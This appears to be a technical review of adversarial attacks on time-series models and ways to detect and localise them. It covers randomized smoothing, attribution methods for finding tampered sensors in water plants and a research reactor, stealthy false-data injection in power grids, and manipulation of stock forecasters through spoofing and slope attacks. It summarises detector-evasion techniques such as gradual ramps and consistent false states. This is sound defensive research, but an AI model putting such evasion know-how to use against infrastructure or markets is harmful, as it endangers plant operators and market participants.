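Some researchers try to make detection unnecessary by proving that small attacks cannot succeed. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) describes the goal as a formal guarantee that no attack within a given budget changes the model's prediction. The budget is usually a limit on the distance between the original series and the altered one.

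For neural networks, an exact proof means solving a large optimisation problem over all the weights. Randomized smoothing is a cheaper route that treats the model as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of the series, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, if a share p of the noisy copies receives the winning class and p is above one half, no change with a total (Euclidean) size below

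R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. In practice p is an estimate from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

For a long series, that radius covers only small changes to each reading. FGSM changes each of n readings by ε, which moves the series an L2 distance of ε√n. For 1,000 readings, a radius of 1.16 covers an ε of only up to 0.037, well below the 0.1 in most of the experiments above. More noise extends the radius but also blurs the patterns that the classifier uses.

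A certificate has one practical advantage over drift: it applies to the received series and doesn't require the clean original. If the received series has a radius of 1.16, any attack that moved it by less than that did not change its label, though the certificate can't show whether an attack took place. Series with a very small radius could go to a person for review, which would make the certificate a rough detector, but it would also flag genuine series that are unusual.

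Certificates may also guarantee less protection than a defender expects. In preliminary tests, *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) found that randomized smoothing did not always defend time-series classifiers effectively, and it proposes an ensemble to strengthen the defense. Belkhouja's objection to the usual norms also applies to Euclidean certificates. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) extends a noise-based certificate to attacks constrained by statistical features of the series. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) instead certifies anomaly detectors under dynamic time warping.

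Sliding windows complicate the proof further. Suppose an attacker has fooled a classifier on one window. The next window drops the oldest reading and adds a new one, and the attacker can alter only the new one because the others are already recorded. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), a study of a classifier that helps align equipment in a particle accelerator, the attack can continue if at least one permitted value of the new reading makes the classifier err again. Proving that no such value exists is a robustness verification problem, so a guarantee for a continuous stream requires a new proof at every step.

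These guarantees only cover attacks within the perturbation budget. An intruder who replays an hour of old tank levels or opens a valve may change the readings by far more than any certified radius.

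## Tests on industrial systems

In water plants and reactors, researchers mostly use explanations to locate an attack after a separate anomaly detector has caught it. The detector raises an alarm when its reconstruction error is too high. An attribution method then ranks the plant's sensors and actuators (pumps, valves and other devices that act on the process) so that an engineer knows where to look first.

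### From an alarm to a suspect

The usual pipeline has five steps:

1. A network trained on normal operation takes a window of recent readings and predicts the next value of every sensor and actuator.
2. The detector squares the difference between each predicted and observed value and averages the squares.
3. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, such as the 99.95th percentile of the errors on normal data.
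4. An attribution method scores each sensor and actuator.
5. The operator receives a list sorted by score.

A simpler version skips the attribution method and ranks the signals by their squared errors from step 2. This can mislead an operator because a plant reacts to false data. Suppose an intruder slightly lowers a tank's level reading and the controller starts a pump to refill the tank. If the squared errors are 1 for the level, 4 for the pump and 9 for the flow in the pipe, the falsified level sensor ranks last.

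Raw errors looked reliable in small early tests. Kravchik and Shabtai traced eight of ten attacks to the right component using a few of the largest errors, while Hwang and Lee, who also computed SHAP values, evaluated only two attacks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, ran a much larger test with data from two water testbeds in Singapore, a small treatment plant called SWaT and a distribution network called WADI. The testbeds' operators had carried out 47 attacks, involving 67 separate manipulations of a sensor or actuator. Fung and colleagues added 89 manipulations of a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process.

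The tests covered five detectors and eight attribution methods. Two of the detectors are statistical and model each sensor separately. The autoregressive model predicts each reading from earlier ones, and PASAD measures how far a signal departs from its normal pattern. The other three are neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that use the last 50 readings of every component. The attribution methods include SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and LEMNA, but not LRP. LEMNA was designed for security models and fits a mixture of linear models around the input.

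SHAP, LIME and LEMNA require a model with a single output, but these networks predict dozens of values. Fung and colleagues therefore used these methods to explain only the prediction for the component with the largest error. The scores describe how the network arrived at that value, which is not quite the same as why the alarm sounded. The gradient methods had no such restriction, so Fung and colleagues used them to explain the total error.

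In an artificial benchmark, Fung and colleagues altered one input by two standard deviations, with no other source of error, and checked where each method ranked it. SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps (here, the gradient multiplied by the input) did best, so the researchers tested only these three on the real attacks, leaving out LIME and integrated gradients. For the CNN on SWaT data, SHAP ranked the altered input at 2.6 on average, compared with 16.4 for raw error.

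However, the benchmark puts raw error at a disadvantage because it alters a reading in the input window but not the observed value that the detector compares with its prediction. In a real attack, the intruder usually falsifies both, which adds directly to the error of the manipulated component.

### Scores at the moment of the alarm

Fung and colleagues divide the rank of the manipulated component by the number of components, so that plants of different sizes can be compared, and average the result over all manipulations. A lower average, called AvgRank, is better, and random ordering gives about 0.5. In a plant with 51 sensors and actuators, an AvgRank of 0.2 means that the manipulated one ranks about tenth on average.

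The table shows AvgRank for the attacks that each network detected. "Alarm" means the 50-step window ends when the alarm sounds, and "start" means it begins when the attack begins.

| | CNN, alarm | CNN, start | GRU, alarm | GRU, start | LSTM, alarm | LSTM, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.139 | 0.214 | 0.171 |
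| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.221 | 0.150 | 0.248 | 0.192 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.242 | 0.083 | 0.236 | 0.107 |

When the alarm was raised, raw error identified the manipulated component more accurately than any of the three attribution methods on every network, but much less accurately than the early studies had suggested. The manipulated component had the largest error in 39% of the attacks that the CNN detected, 30% for the GRU and 24% for the LSTM. In more than a quarter of cases, its error was not among the ten largest.

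The statistical detectors did worse. The autoregressive model ranked the right component first for 8% of attacks, and PASAD did so for 18%. Fung and colleagues suggest that because these detectors ignore the links between components, everything that responds to the manipulation also looks abnormal.

### Why the timing matters

If the alarm sounds five steps into an attack, the attribution method has only five readings from the attack in a window of 50. If it sounds several minutes in, the window may be full of side effects. In one SWaT attack, the operators raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger the GRU's alarm, which sounded more than 100 seconds later, when other readings had drifted from their expected values.

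A window that begins with the attack avoids both problems. When Fung and colleagues used such windows, LEMNA's AvgRank fell by more than half on all three networks, and SHAP's fell by between 20% and 28%. They conclude that attribution methods outperform raw error with these windows, but their table clearly supports this only for LEMNA. SHAP was slightly worse than raw error on the CNN and slightly better on the other two networks. Even with the exact start time, SHAP did little or no better than raw error measured at the alarm, which doesn't require knowing when the attack began.

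Early alarms were the larger problem for LEMNA. Its AvgRank was between 0.36 and 0.40 when the alarm sounded within 50 steps, and between 0.10 and 0.12 when it took more than 100. SHAP also had trouble with late alarms. On the CNN, its AvgRank was 0.279 for alarms in the first 50 steps, 0.113 for those in the next 50 and 0.182 for later ones. The middle group contains only ten attacks, so its score is uncertain.

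A defender does not know when an attack began, but can wait for more data after an early alarm. If the alarm was late, an engineer can try earlier windows from the plant's archive of past readings.

The archive may also help with attacks that the detector missed. For the CNN, raw error's AvgRank rose from 0.164 to 0.334 on missed attacks, while SHAP's hardly changed (0.167 to 0.172). The input therefore contained traces of the manipulation even though the total error stayed below the threshold. SHAP's ranking alone can't reveal an attack, because it puts some component first on a normal day too. An engineer would need another reason to examine that minute of data, such as an overflowing tank.

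### Valves, pumps and gradual changes

Accuracy also depended on what the attacker manipulated. These are the AvgRanks for the CNN, with windows that begin at the start of the attack:

| | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

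On/off actuators were the hardest to locate with every method. Fung and colleagues think this is probably because the methods treat a valve's state as continuous. SHAP and LEMNA can therefore query the network with an input in which a valve is 40% open, a state that a two-position valve never has.

Small manipulations were also hard to locate. The correlation between the size of the change (on a logarithmic scale) and SHAP's AvgRank was between −0.50 and −0.60, so the right component tended to rank nearer the top when the change was larger. The two difficulties overlap. If a valve is open half the time and its states are coded as 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so flipping the valve never moves the reading more than one standard deviation from the average, even if the sabotage is severe.

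Some of the gap between discrete and continuous actuators may come from the choice of plants. SWaT's pumps and valves have discrete states, whereas the Tennessee Eastman simulation adjusts its valves continuously, so the comparison is largely between real attacks and simulated ones. LEMNA's AvgRank on the CNN was 0.070 for attacks on one component and 0.252 for attacks on several, but this comparison has the same problem because only the water testbeds include attacks on several components.

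An attacker can also make localisation harder by changing a reading gradually. Most attacks in the public data replace a reading with a constant. In the simulator, Fung and colleagues compared constant attacks with steady ramps to the same final value, using the five sensors where all three networks detected every version. On the CNN, ramps increased the average delay before the alarm from 200 to 1,232 seconds. LEMNA's AvgRank at the alarm went from 0.117 to 0.551, no better than random ordering, and SHAP's went from 0.223 to 0.362. Raw error was best for both attack types, at 0.075 for constants and 0.147 for ramps. There were only five cases, but they suggest that LEMNA's lead depends on abrupt attacks.

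### Combining methods and asking operators

Raw error was better at locating manipulated sensors at the alarm, while the attribution methods were better with continuous actuators. Fung and colleagues therefore combined raw error (e), the saliency map (g) and LEMNA (l), after normalising each:

- score of a sensor = e + g + l
- score of an actuator = e + β(g + l)

With β above 1, the attribution methods get more weight when the component is an actuator. The combination, which does not include SHAP, outperformed each of its parts at most time steps. The best results came from a β of 2.5 and a window ending 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Fung and colleagues do not describe using a separate set of attacks to choose β, so the gain may be somewhat smaller in a new plant. The best β was between 1.5 and 3.25 for all three plants, so the exact choice does not seem critical.

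They also asked seven people who work with industrial systems to rate, from 1 to 5, the usefulness of hypothetical lists of suspected components from a plant with 34 components. The error rate is the share of attacks where the manipulated component is missing from the list.

| Components shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
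| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

The high error rates roughly match raw error on SWaT, and the medium ones match the combined method. A sorted list of all 34 components, which cannot omit the right one, scored 2.43. That is higher than any shorter list with a high error rate, so these participants would rather scroll through a long list than risk missing the cause. Some of them also complained that false alarms already send them on fruitless searches, and an attribution method will pick out a component for a false alarm as readily as for a real one. The survey recorded opinions about imagined screens, and nobody has measured whether the lists help an engineer find a tampered component faster.

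### Replayed signals at a research reactor

Much higher figures come from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University with fully digital controls. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, report that their system identified the replayed signals and the duration of the attack with at least 95% accuracy.

Vasili and colleagues used nine signals: three measures of neutrons and power, the positions of three control rods, and whether each rod was moving in, moving out or still. They trained an LSTM autoencoder to reconstruct ten-second windows of these signals from 47 recordings of normal operation, each about an hour and a half long. They then trained it further on 20 of their 24 recordings of emergency shutdowns, in which the rods drop into the core and the power falls within seconds.

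The simulated attacker records 20 seconds of steady operation. Just after an operator presses the shutdown button, the attacker replays the recording five times in a row, so the falsified signals indicate for 100 seconds that the reactor is still running. The first test falsifies one signal, and each further test adds another, up to six.

When the reconstruction error passes a threshold, a modified version of WindowSHAP scores each signal's contribution to the error. To simulate a signal's absence, the standard version replaces it with its overall average, which would be strange during a shutdown. Vasili and colleagues instead use the value expected at that moment of the shutdown. A signal that follows the expected curve scores near zero, while one that stays at full power gets a high positive score.

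With a threshold of 0.15, the autoencoder classified at least 96% of the seconds correctly in all six tests. The attack takes up about 100 of 800 seconds, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 87.5%. With a threshold of 0.25, accuracy in the one-signal test was only 86%. The 0.15 threshold looks good partly because Vasili and colleagues already had the results on attacked data when they singled it out. On a normal shutdown, the autoencoder was 97% accurate at that threshold, with roughly 24 seconds of false alarms.

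For localisation, the system marked between 95% and 99% of each replayed signal's duration. Most errors came at the start of the attack or just after it ended. In the first ten seconds, the true signals had not yet moved far from their steady values, and for about ten seconds after the attack, the window still contained replayed data.

These replays were easy to recognise for at least three reasons. The recording came from the wrong phase of operation, so within about 15 seconds the replayed power was near its full value when it should have been close to zero. The three rod states remained accurate in every test and contradicted the falsified signals. An operator who had just pressed the shutdown button would also expect the power to fall and might question a display that showed no change.

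The defender also knew what each signal should look like. An engineer could therefore subtract this expected curve from each observed signal and look for large differences, without an autoencoder or SHAP. Vasili and colleagues do not compare their system with this subtraction or with raw reconstruction errors, so SHAP's contribution is unknown. It is also unclear whether the expected curve comes from earlier shutdowns or from the true record of the shutdown under attack. If it comes from the true record, the system would be using the data that the attacker had overwritten.

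A harder test would replay an old shutdown during a new one, or replay steady readings during steady operation while the attacker makes a small change to the reactor. The replayed values would then fit the phase of operation. If the attacker replayed all nine signals, the values would also be consistent with each other.

Vasili and colleagues observed that each signal's Shapley value shrank as the number of falsified signals grew, because the total error is split among them. A fixed cut-off for flagging a signal as falsified could therefore miss some when an attacker falsifies many at once. They also argue that the repeating pattern in the scores identifies the attack as a replay, but they tested no other kind of attack. The pattern repeats because the attack loops the same 20 seconds, so replaying one long recording would not produce it.

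The framework fixes a weakness in an earlier one from the same laboratory, which Dahm and colleagues published in 2025. The earlier framework predicted one critical signal and used Shapley values to explain the difference between the predicted and observed values. It failed if the attacker falsified that signal, whereas the new framework's autoencoder reconstructs all nine signals.

### Grouped signals and pairs of signals in water plants

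ShaTS, which groups a component's readings before computing Shapley values, gave better results on SWaT than scoring every input separately. Franco de la Peña and colleagues trained an LSTM to classify ten-second windows as normal or attacked. The network was trained on labelled attacks, so it outputs a probability of attack, which ShaTS can explain directly. The network detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. The researchers then averaged each component's share of the attribution over the whole attack and checked whether the manipulated component ranked highest.

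| | Right sensor or actuator | Right stage of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| ShaTS | 14 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Kernel SHAP, scores added up afterwards | 6 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

In an attack on the chemical sensor AIT504, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the attribution. Kernel SHAP gave it 17.8%, slightly less than the 17.9% it gave another sensor. However, ShaTS sometimes concentrated attribution on the wrong component. In two attacks that manipulated pump P101 and other components, it gave 88% and 92% to P102, another pump in the same stage, which the attackers had not manipulated.

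Attacks on valves were again difficult to locate. ShaTS attributed one to the level of the tank downstream and another to a neighbouring valve. A third targeted MV504, which was not among the 44 components in the model's input, so no attribution method could have identified it. ShaTS still identified the right stage in all three cases, so an engineer would not have to search the other five.

Grouping may explain only part of the difference between the two methods. ShaTS sampled up to 880 combinations for each of its 44 groups, whereas Kernel SHAP estimated the scores of all 690 inputs from 3,428 combinations in total. Some of Kernel SHAP's errors may therefore be sampling noise. Running Kernel SHAP on the same 44 groups would have separated the effect of grouping from that of sampling.

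The training and test data also contain parts of the same attacks. Franco de la Peña and colleagues cut the record into stretches of 1,000 seconds and used the last fifth of each for testing. For 12 of the 21 detected attacks, neither the start nor the end fell in the test data, so other parts of those attacks were almost certainly in the training data. The results may therefore not carry over to attacks the network has not seen.

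Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, argue that methods such as SHAP and LIME miss how sensors and actuators work together. Their alternative is a factorization machine, a type of model first developed for recommendation systems. Like LIME, it fits a simple function to the detector's outputs on noisy copies of the input, but the function also has a term for every pair of components:

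ŷ = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

The second sum runs over all pairs of components. Each component i has a short list of numbers vᵢ, and the product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ gives the strength of the interaction between i and j. The 51 components form 1,275 pairs, but ten numbers per component make only 510 values. A component's final score combines its own weight wᵢ with the strength of its interactions.

The criticism of SHAP is only partly fair. SHAP counts interactions, as in the earlier example of the pressure and valve alarm, but unlike the factorization machine, it does not show that two inputs acted as a pair.

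Avdalović and colleagues used an LSTM detector and averaged the scores over the 50 time steps after each alarm. The table shows AvgRank, and each column uses whichever factorization machine setting scored better.

| | SWaT, all attacks | SWaT, several components | WADI, one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine | 0.338 | 0.154 | 0.122 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.189 | 0.154 |
| LEMNA | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.117 |
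| LIME | 0.359 | 0.171 | 0.366 |

SHAP had the best AvgRank over all SWaT attacks. The factorization machine did best only on attacks against several components, and the detector caught only eight of those. On WADI, SHAP ranked the right component first in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for the factorization machine.

The study also reports LIME's scores on real attacks, which Fung and colleagues left out. LIME never ranked the correct component first, and on WADI it ranked it in the top ten only 2.5% of the time. Yet on SWaT attacks that targeted several components, LIME had a better AvgRank than SHAP and LEMNA. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that LIME fails because it ignores interactions.

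Avdalović and colleagues found attacks on several components easier to locate than average, whereas Fung and colleagues found them harder. Different scoring may explain this. Fung and colleagues ranked each manipulated component separately, but Avdalović and colleagues do not explain how they scored these attacks, and counting only the best-ranked manipulated component would lower the average rank. They also omit raw error from their comparison, although it outperformed SHAP and LEMNA at the moment of the alarm in Fung and colleagues' study.

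### Power grids and the limits of the data

In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) examined how much the evaluation method overstates the performance of an attack detector for power grids. Their detector, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), classifies half-second windows as normal or as one of five attacks, using 22 features of the electrical measurements and 12 of the network traffic. They explain its decisions with SHAP.

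Hoque and colleagues obtained an average F1-score of 0.96 over the six classes when they shuffled the windows before splitting them into training and test sets. The score fell to 0.88, with a margin of 0.06, when they trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones. Shuffling raised the scores of every type of model they tried, and the increases were larger than the differences between the non-linear models in the fairer, time-ordered test. Researchers who compare models on shuffled data could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

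Splitting by time does not remove every shortcut. The dataset contains only 1,529 windows, and each class comes from a separate recording. A model can therefore score well by learning the conditions on the day of a recording, such as grid load. SHAP would then correctly attribute the model's predictions to features that have nothing to do with the attack.

Hoque and colleagues also argue that what a detector can find depends more on its input data than on the type of model. The header of a network message records who sent it, when and in what format, while the payload holds the reported value. On real traffic from electrical substations, a detector that used only the traffic's structure and timing caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the traffic's structure, but only 11% to 35% of those that falsified values. Localisation has the same limit, because attributions over header features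 cannot be used to identify a falsified voltage, just as none could be used to identify the missing valve in SWaT.

Physical measurements don't solve the problem if the attacker knows the grid. On a simulated grid with 14 nodes, Hoque and colleagues added false data of the form Hc, as described earlier, and the residual was 0.0039 with and without the attack. They then used the full non-linear equations of the grid, where an attacker who wants the operator to see state xₐ instead of the true state x adds

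a = h(xₐ) − h(x)

Here h is the function that maps each state to its readings. The residual again stays the same. Ranking components by their residuals would therefore reveal nothing, because every reading is consistent with the false state.

Two further tests use the estimated state itself. The first predicts the next state from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors over time. An attacker can evade it by moving the state so slowly that the prediction adapts. The second learns from normal data how the voltages and angles across the grid vary together, and measures how far the estimated state lies from those patterns. This distance does not depend on the speed of the attack. On a simulated grid with 118 nodes, the second test detected every attack that shifted an angle by at least 0.05 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected 48% of attacks, compared with 14% for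 the first test.

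## Simulated attacks on financial price series

A price forecasting model predicts price movements from recent market data, and an automated trading program may buy or sell on that prediction within milliseconds. Someone who can manipulate the prediction can therefore profit from the resulting trades. False share prices are harder to recognise than false readings from a water plant, because a defender can check the plant's readings against the physics of its tanks and pipes, and share prices follow no comparable law.

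### What an attacker can change

An attacker can falsify the data before it reaches the forecaster, tamper with the forecaster's software, or change the real data by trading in the market.

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) study attacks that alter the price data sent to trading programs. The attacker might be a dishonest broker, someone who has broken into an honest broker's systems, or an intruder who intercepts the data between a broker and one trading program. Prices change so fast that a perturbation computed for the current minute is out of date before the attacker can use it. The researchers therefore computed a single perturbation from three days of old prices, designed to push the forecast in a chosen direction whatever the later prices are. They tested it on minute-by-minute prices of S&P 500 shares from the next six weeks and report that it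 fooled three kinds of neural network, even when the attacker did not know the target model.

Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, considers malware in the software that runs the forecaster, which alters the data after any filter has checked them. A checksum of the program files would reveal tampering by an outsider, but not by a developer who made the change before anyone computed the checksum.

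An attacker can change the input of a model that uses order book data without breaking into any system, because anyone who trades can add to the book. An order book is an exchange's published list of offers to buy and sell a share that nobody has yet accepted. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020), the models' input is the average price of these offers, weighted by the number of shares. Suppose the book contains offers to buy 100 shares at $9.99 and to sell 100 at $10.01, an average of $10.00. If the attacker offers to buy another 100 at $9.99, the average falls to about $9.997, although nobody has traded and the best prices have not changed.

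The attacker has to keep such orders inconspicuous and limit their cost, since other traders may accept them. Goldblum and colleagues rediscovered spoofing with their algorithms. In spoofing, a trader fakes supply or demand with orders that they often intend to cancel. The United States banned this practice in 2010. Small orders can have a large effect on a model's input. In an example from *Towards Robust Representation of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (2021), four orders, each of size 1, change the 20 numbers that describe the order book by a total of nearly 400.

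If an attacker falsifies the price feed or tampers with the software, the true price is still available elsewhere. A defender can compare the model's input with prices from a second supplier, and a 2% gap in a large company's closing price would be obvious without machine learning. A traffic monitor has no clean copy to compare against. Comparing suppliers fails if the attacker moves the price by trading, because every supplier then reports the same manipulated but real price.

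### Volatility as cover

Nehemya and colleagues note that errors are common in high-frequency market data, so some trading programs discard abnormal changes before forecasting. An attacker who knows this will keep each false change within the normal range.

Suppose a share's daily changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, and the attacker adds 0.5 percentage points to one of them. Even a detector given the size and direction of the shift can reach a ROC-AUC of only 0.64. If the attacker shifts 30 changes by the same amount and the detector is given the direction of each, the ROC-AUC rises to 0.97. A defender normally doesn't know the directions, but if the attacker reuses a pattern, as Nehemya and colleagues do, a defender who recovers it once can search for it in later data.

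Volatility also varies over time, so a filter with a fixed threshold either lets large perturbations through in calm months or discards genuine prices in a crisis.

### An early simulation with Google's share price

*Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on a one-dimensional convolutional network. Gallagher and colleagues trained the network on Google's daily share price from 2006 to 2014 and attacked it on later data, up to 2018. The network takes 30 daily price changes as input and recommends buying or selling based on its prediction of the price 14 days ahead.

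They limited FGSM's perturbations to the average daily price change, about $4.54. At that limit, the network's loss rose from 4.95 to 18.72, and its simulated trading profit fell. But a forecaster that always gave even odds would have a loss of 0.69. If 4.95 is the average per prediction, the network was often confidently wrong before the attack.

Gallagher and colleagues also devised the Single Value attack, which changes only the most influential of the 30 entries, by up to $10.42. It reduced profit about half as much as FGSM did.

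The simulation gives the attacker more freedom than a real attacker would have. Gallagher and colleagues perturb each window separately, so if the windows advance one day at a time, the same day can have up to 30 different false values. The false changes also have to add up to a believable price, and thirty shifts of $4.54 in the same direction would put the final price off by $136.

In a third attack, Gallagher and colleagues poisoned the training data by reversing the labels of 10% of the windows. This turned a simulated profit of $2,748 into a loss of $915, although accuracy fell only slightly. Explanation-based detection would help little here, because the inputs at prediction time are genuine and any profile of normal attributions would come from the poisoned model. The researchers discussed possible defenses but did not test a detector.

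### Bending the slope of a forecast

Luszczynski attacked a more modern forecaster, N-HiTS, which processes a series at several sampling rates and adds up the resulting forecasts. He trained it on about ten years of daily prices for 360 S&P 500 stocks. The model uses 100 days of prices to predict the next 20, and he averaged overlapping predictions into one long forecast.

Luszczynski designed the attacks to make forecasts trend up or down, because an attacker gains little from a forecast that is merely wrong. The General Slope Attack changes the slope between the first and last points of the forecast, and the Least-Squares Slope Attack changes the slope of its best-fit line. The table shows average results on the first 300 days of the test stocks, with the attacks allowed to change each price by at most 2% of the stock's median price.

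| | Average error | Slope between ends | Best-fit slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.15 | 0.0337 | 0.0222 |
| Basic iterative method | 3.38 | 0.0348 | 0.0239 |
| General Slope, up | 2.26 | 0.0676 | 0.0277 |
| General Slope, down | 2.23 | −0.0002 | 0.0175 |
| Least-Squares Slope, up | 2.49 | 0.0538 | 0.0496 |
| Least-Squares Slope, down | 2.71 | 0.0156 | −0.0050 |

The General Slope Attack doubled the slope between the first and last points of the forecast, raising the predicted gain over 200 days from about $6.70 to about $13.50. The average error grew by only 5%, compared with 57% for the basic iterative method, so a trader who monitors the forecaster's error might not notice the attack. Even with a perturbation limit of 0.5%, the slope rose by 30%.

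Luszczynski's attack assigns one false price to each day, which avoids conflicts between windows. However, it computes all 300 false prices together, which requires prices that a live attacker would not yet have. The attack is therefore closer to tampering with a stored price history than with a live feed.

Luszczynski then trained a four-layer convolutional network to separate attacked price series from clean ones. It was 52.1% accurate for the General Slope Attack and 56.3% for the Least-Squares version. The reported scores are consistent with a test on 72 clean and 72 attacked series, which is too few for either result to be clearly better than guessing. Specificity was 28% and 26%, so if the term has its usual meaning here, the detector flagged nearly three quarters of the clean series as attacked.

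The same kind of detector was 92.8% accurate against a third attack, which uses a generative network to produce entire false series. These series matched many statistics of real returns, but they all looked alike, rising sharply and then falling steeply. Luszczynski's undergraduate project used only one target model and one type of detector. It shows that a simple detector can miss slope attacks, but a better one might catch them.

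### Detection by disagreement

A detector can also examine how models respond to the prices. *RobustFTS* (2026) compares forecasters with different architectures and treats disagreement between them as a sign of attack, because a perturbation that exploits the weaknesses of one architecture often has less effect on another. For example, three forecasters might predict rises of 0.9%, 1.0% and 1.1%. If an attack moves one prediction to −2% and barely changes the others, the disagreement is obvious. The detector needs neither attributions nor a clean copy of the data.

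To make the forecasts harder to manipulate, the defense also adds random noise in proportion to recent volatility and trains the models on attacked examples that stay within realistic market limits. The complete system raised the share of robust predictions from 12.4% to 73.2%, while its error on clean data grew by 2%. The detector caught 89.4% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%.

*RobustFTS* leaves adaptive attacks to future work, along with forecasts beyond the next day. An attacker who knows about the detector would try to push all the forecasters in the same direction, so that they are wrong but still agree. Nehemya and colleagues developed a pattern meant to work on any model, which would be a natural first test.

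The false alarm rate is also high for routine use. If 1% of 10,000 forecasts were attacked, the detector would catch about 89 of the 100 attacks and raise 495 false alarms, a precision of 15%. A program that makes a forecast every minute of a 6.5-hour trading day would receive about 20 false alarms a day for each share.

*RobustFTS* also found that Lag-Llama and TimeGPT, two general-purpose forecasters known as foundation models, were 18 to 21 percentage points more vulnerable than task-specific models. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) found that small perturbations can severely degrade foundation models or steer their forecasts. The paper leaves detection to future work.

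### What finance uses SHAP and LIME for

Finance researchers mostly use SHAP and LIME to explain forecasts. In *Evaluating Transparency*, Valensky and Mohaghegh applied both to an LSTM, a convolutional network and a decision tree that forecast the S&P 500 from daily data for 1982 to 2023. They also used permutation importance, which shuffles one input column and measures how much the error grows. The LSTM relied mainly on the latest day. The convolutional network did not use that day but used the two before it, which Valensky and Mohaghegh take as a sign that slightly older prices may be more predictive. None of the models made much use of trading volume.

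The convolutional network's design may be the real reason. Its first layer combines neighbouring days and neighbouring columns, and a pooling layer reduces each two-by-two block to one value. With common default settings, pooling discards any row or column left over. The six data columns become five after the first layer, so pooling would discard the only column that includes volume. With an even number of days in the window, it would also discard the only row that includes the latest day. If so, the SHAP and LIME explanations were correct and revealed a flaw in the network. They also showed that an attacker would gain nothing by falsifying the latest price.

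For the decision tree, SHAP and LIME ranked the closing price first, while permutation importance assigned 88.6% of the total importance to the adjusted closing price. An index has no dividends or share splits to adjust for, so the two columns are normally identical. A detector that monitored this ranking could therefore raise an alarm just because importance had shifted from one column to the other.

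*TimeSHAP* (2020) adapts Kernel SHAP to sequences of events, such as the actions on a bank account, and groups older, unimportant events to save computation. Fraud analysts used its explanations to confirm that a model had recognised a typical account takeover, in which someone enrols, logs in and makes a transaction. Neither the fraud model nor TimeSHAP checks for attacks on the model itself.

Some trading systems already check forecasts before acting on them. *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (Isufaj, Mollá and Prendinger, 2025) uses a second model to reject unreliable forecasts for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This filter raised precision on predicted rises from 55% to 70% but cut recall from 52% to 7%. It was not tested on attacked data. It might block some bad forecasts during an attack, but it rejects most forecasts on ordinary days, so a rejection is weak evidence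 of tampering.

### The missing test

Searches of arXiv and the web found no study that uses attributions to detect attacks on price or transaction sequences. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also note that the two main studies they compare lack effective detection. These are a study by Gallagher and colleagues and *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021), which attacks models that read bank transactions. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues mistakenly credit the Single Value attack to the transaction study.

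The closest work is *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025), which uses tables of credit data with no time order. FGSM and PGD, with an ε of 0.05, lowered a credit model's ROC-AUC from 0.735 to about 0.658. Both attacks also made the SHAP values less similar to those of clean inputs, PGD more so than FGSM. According to Baviskar, the explanations often shift before the model's performance drops, so a shift could serve as an early warning.

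The paper gives no similarity figures to support that suggestion. Similarity would give an early warning only if it fell at perturbations too small to affect performance, but an ε of 0.01 already lowered the ROC-AUC to about 0.712. Baviskar also compares each attacked input with its clean version, as in the drift experiment on network traffic, and does not report a detector or a false alarm rate.

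A proper test on prices would start with attacks that someone could carry out, using one false value per time step and no knowledge of future prices. The detector would use only the received series and a profile of normal attributions from earlier data. Researchers would also have to check that the attributions are faithful to the forecaster, and compare the detector with a volatility filter, a second price feed and disagreement between models.

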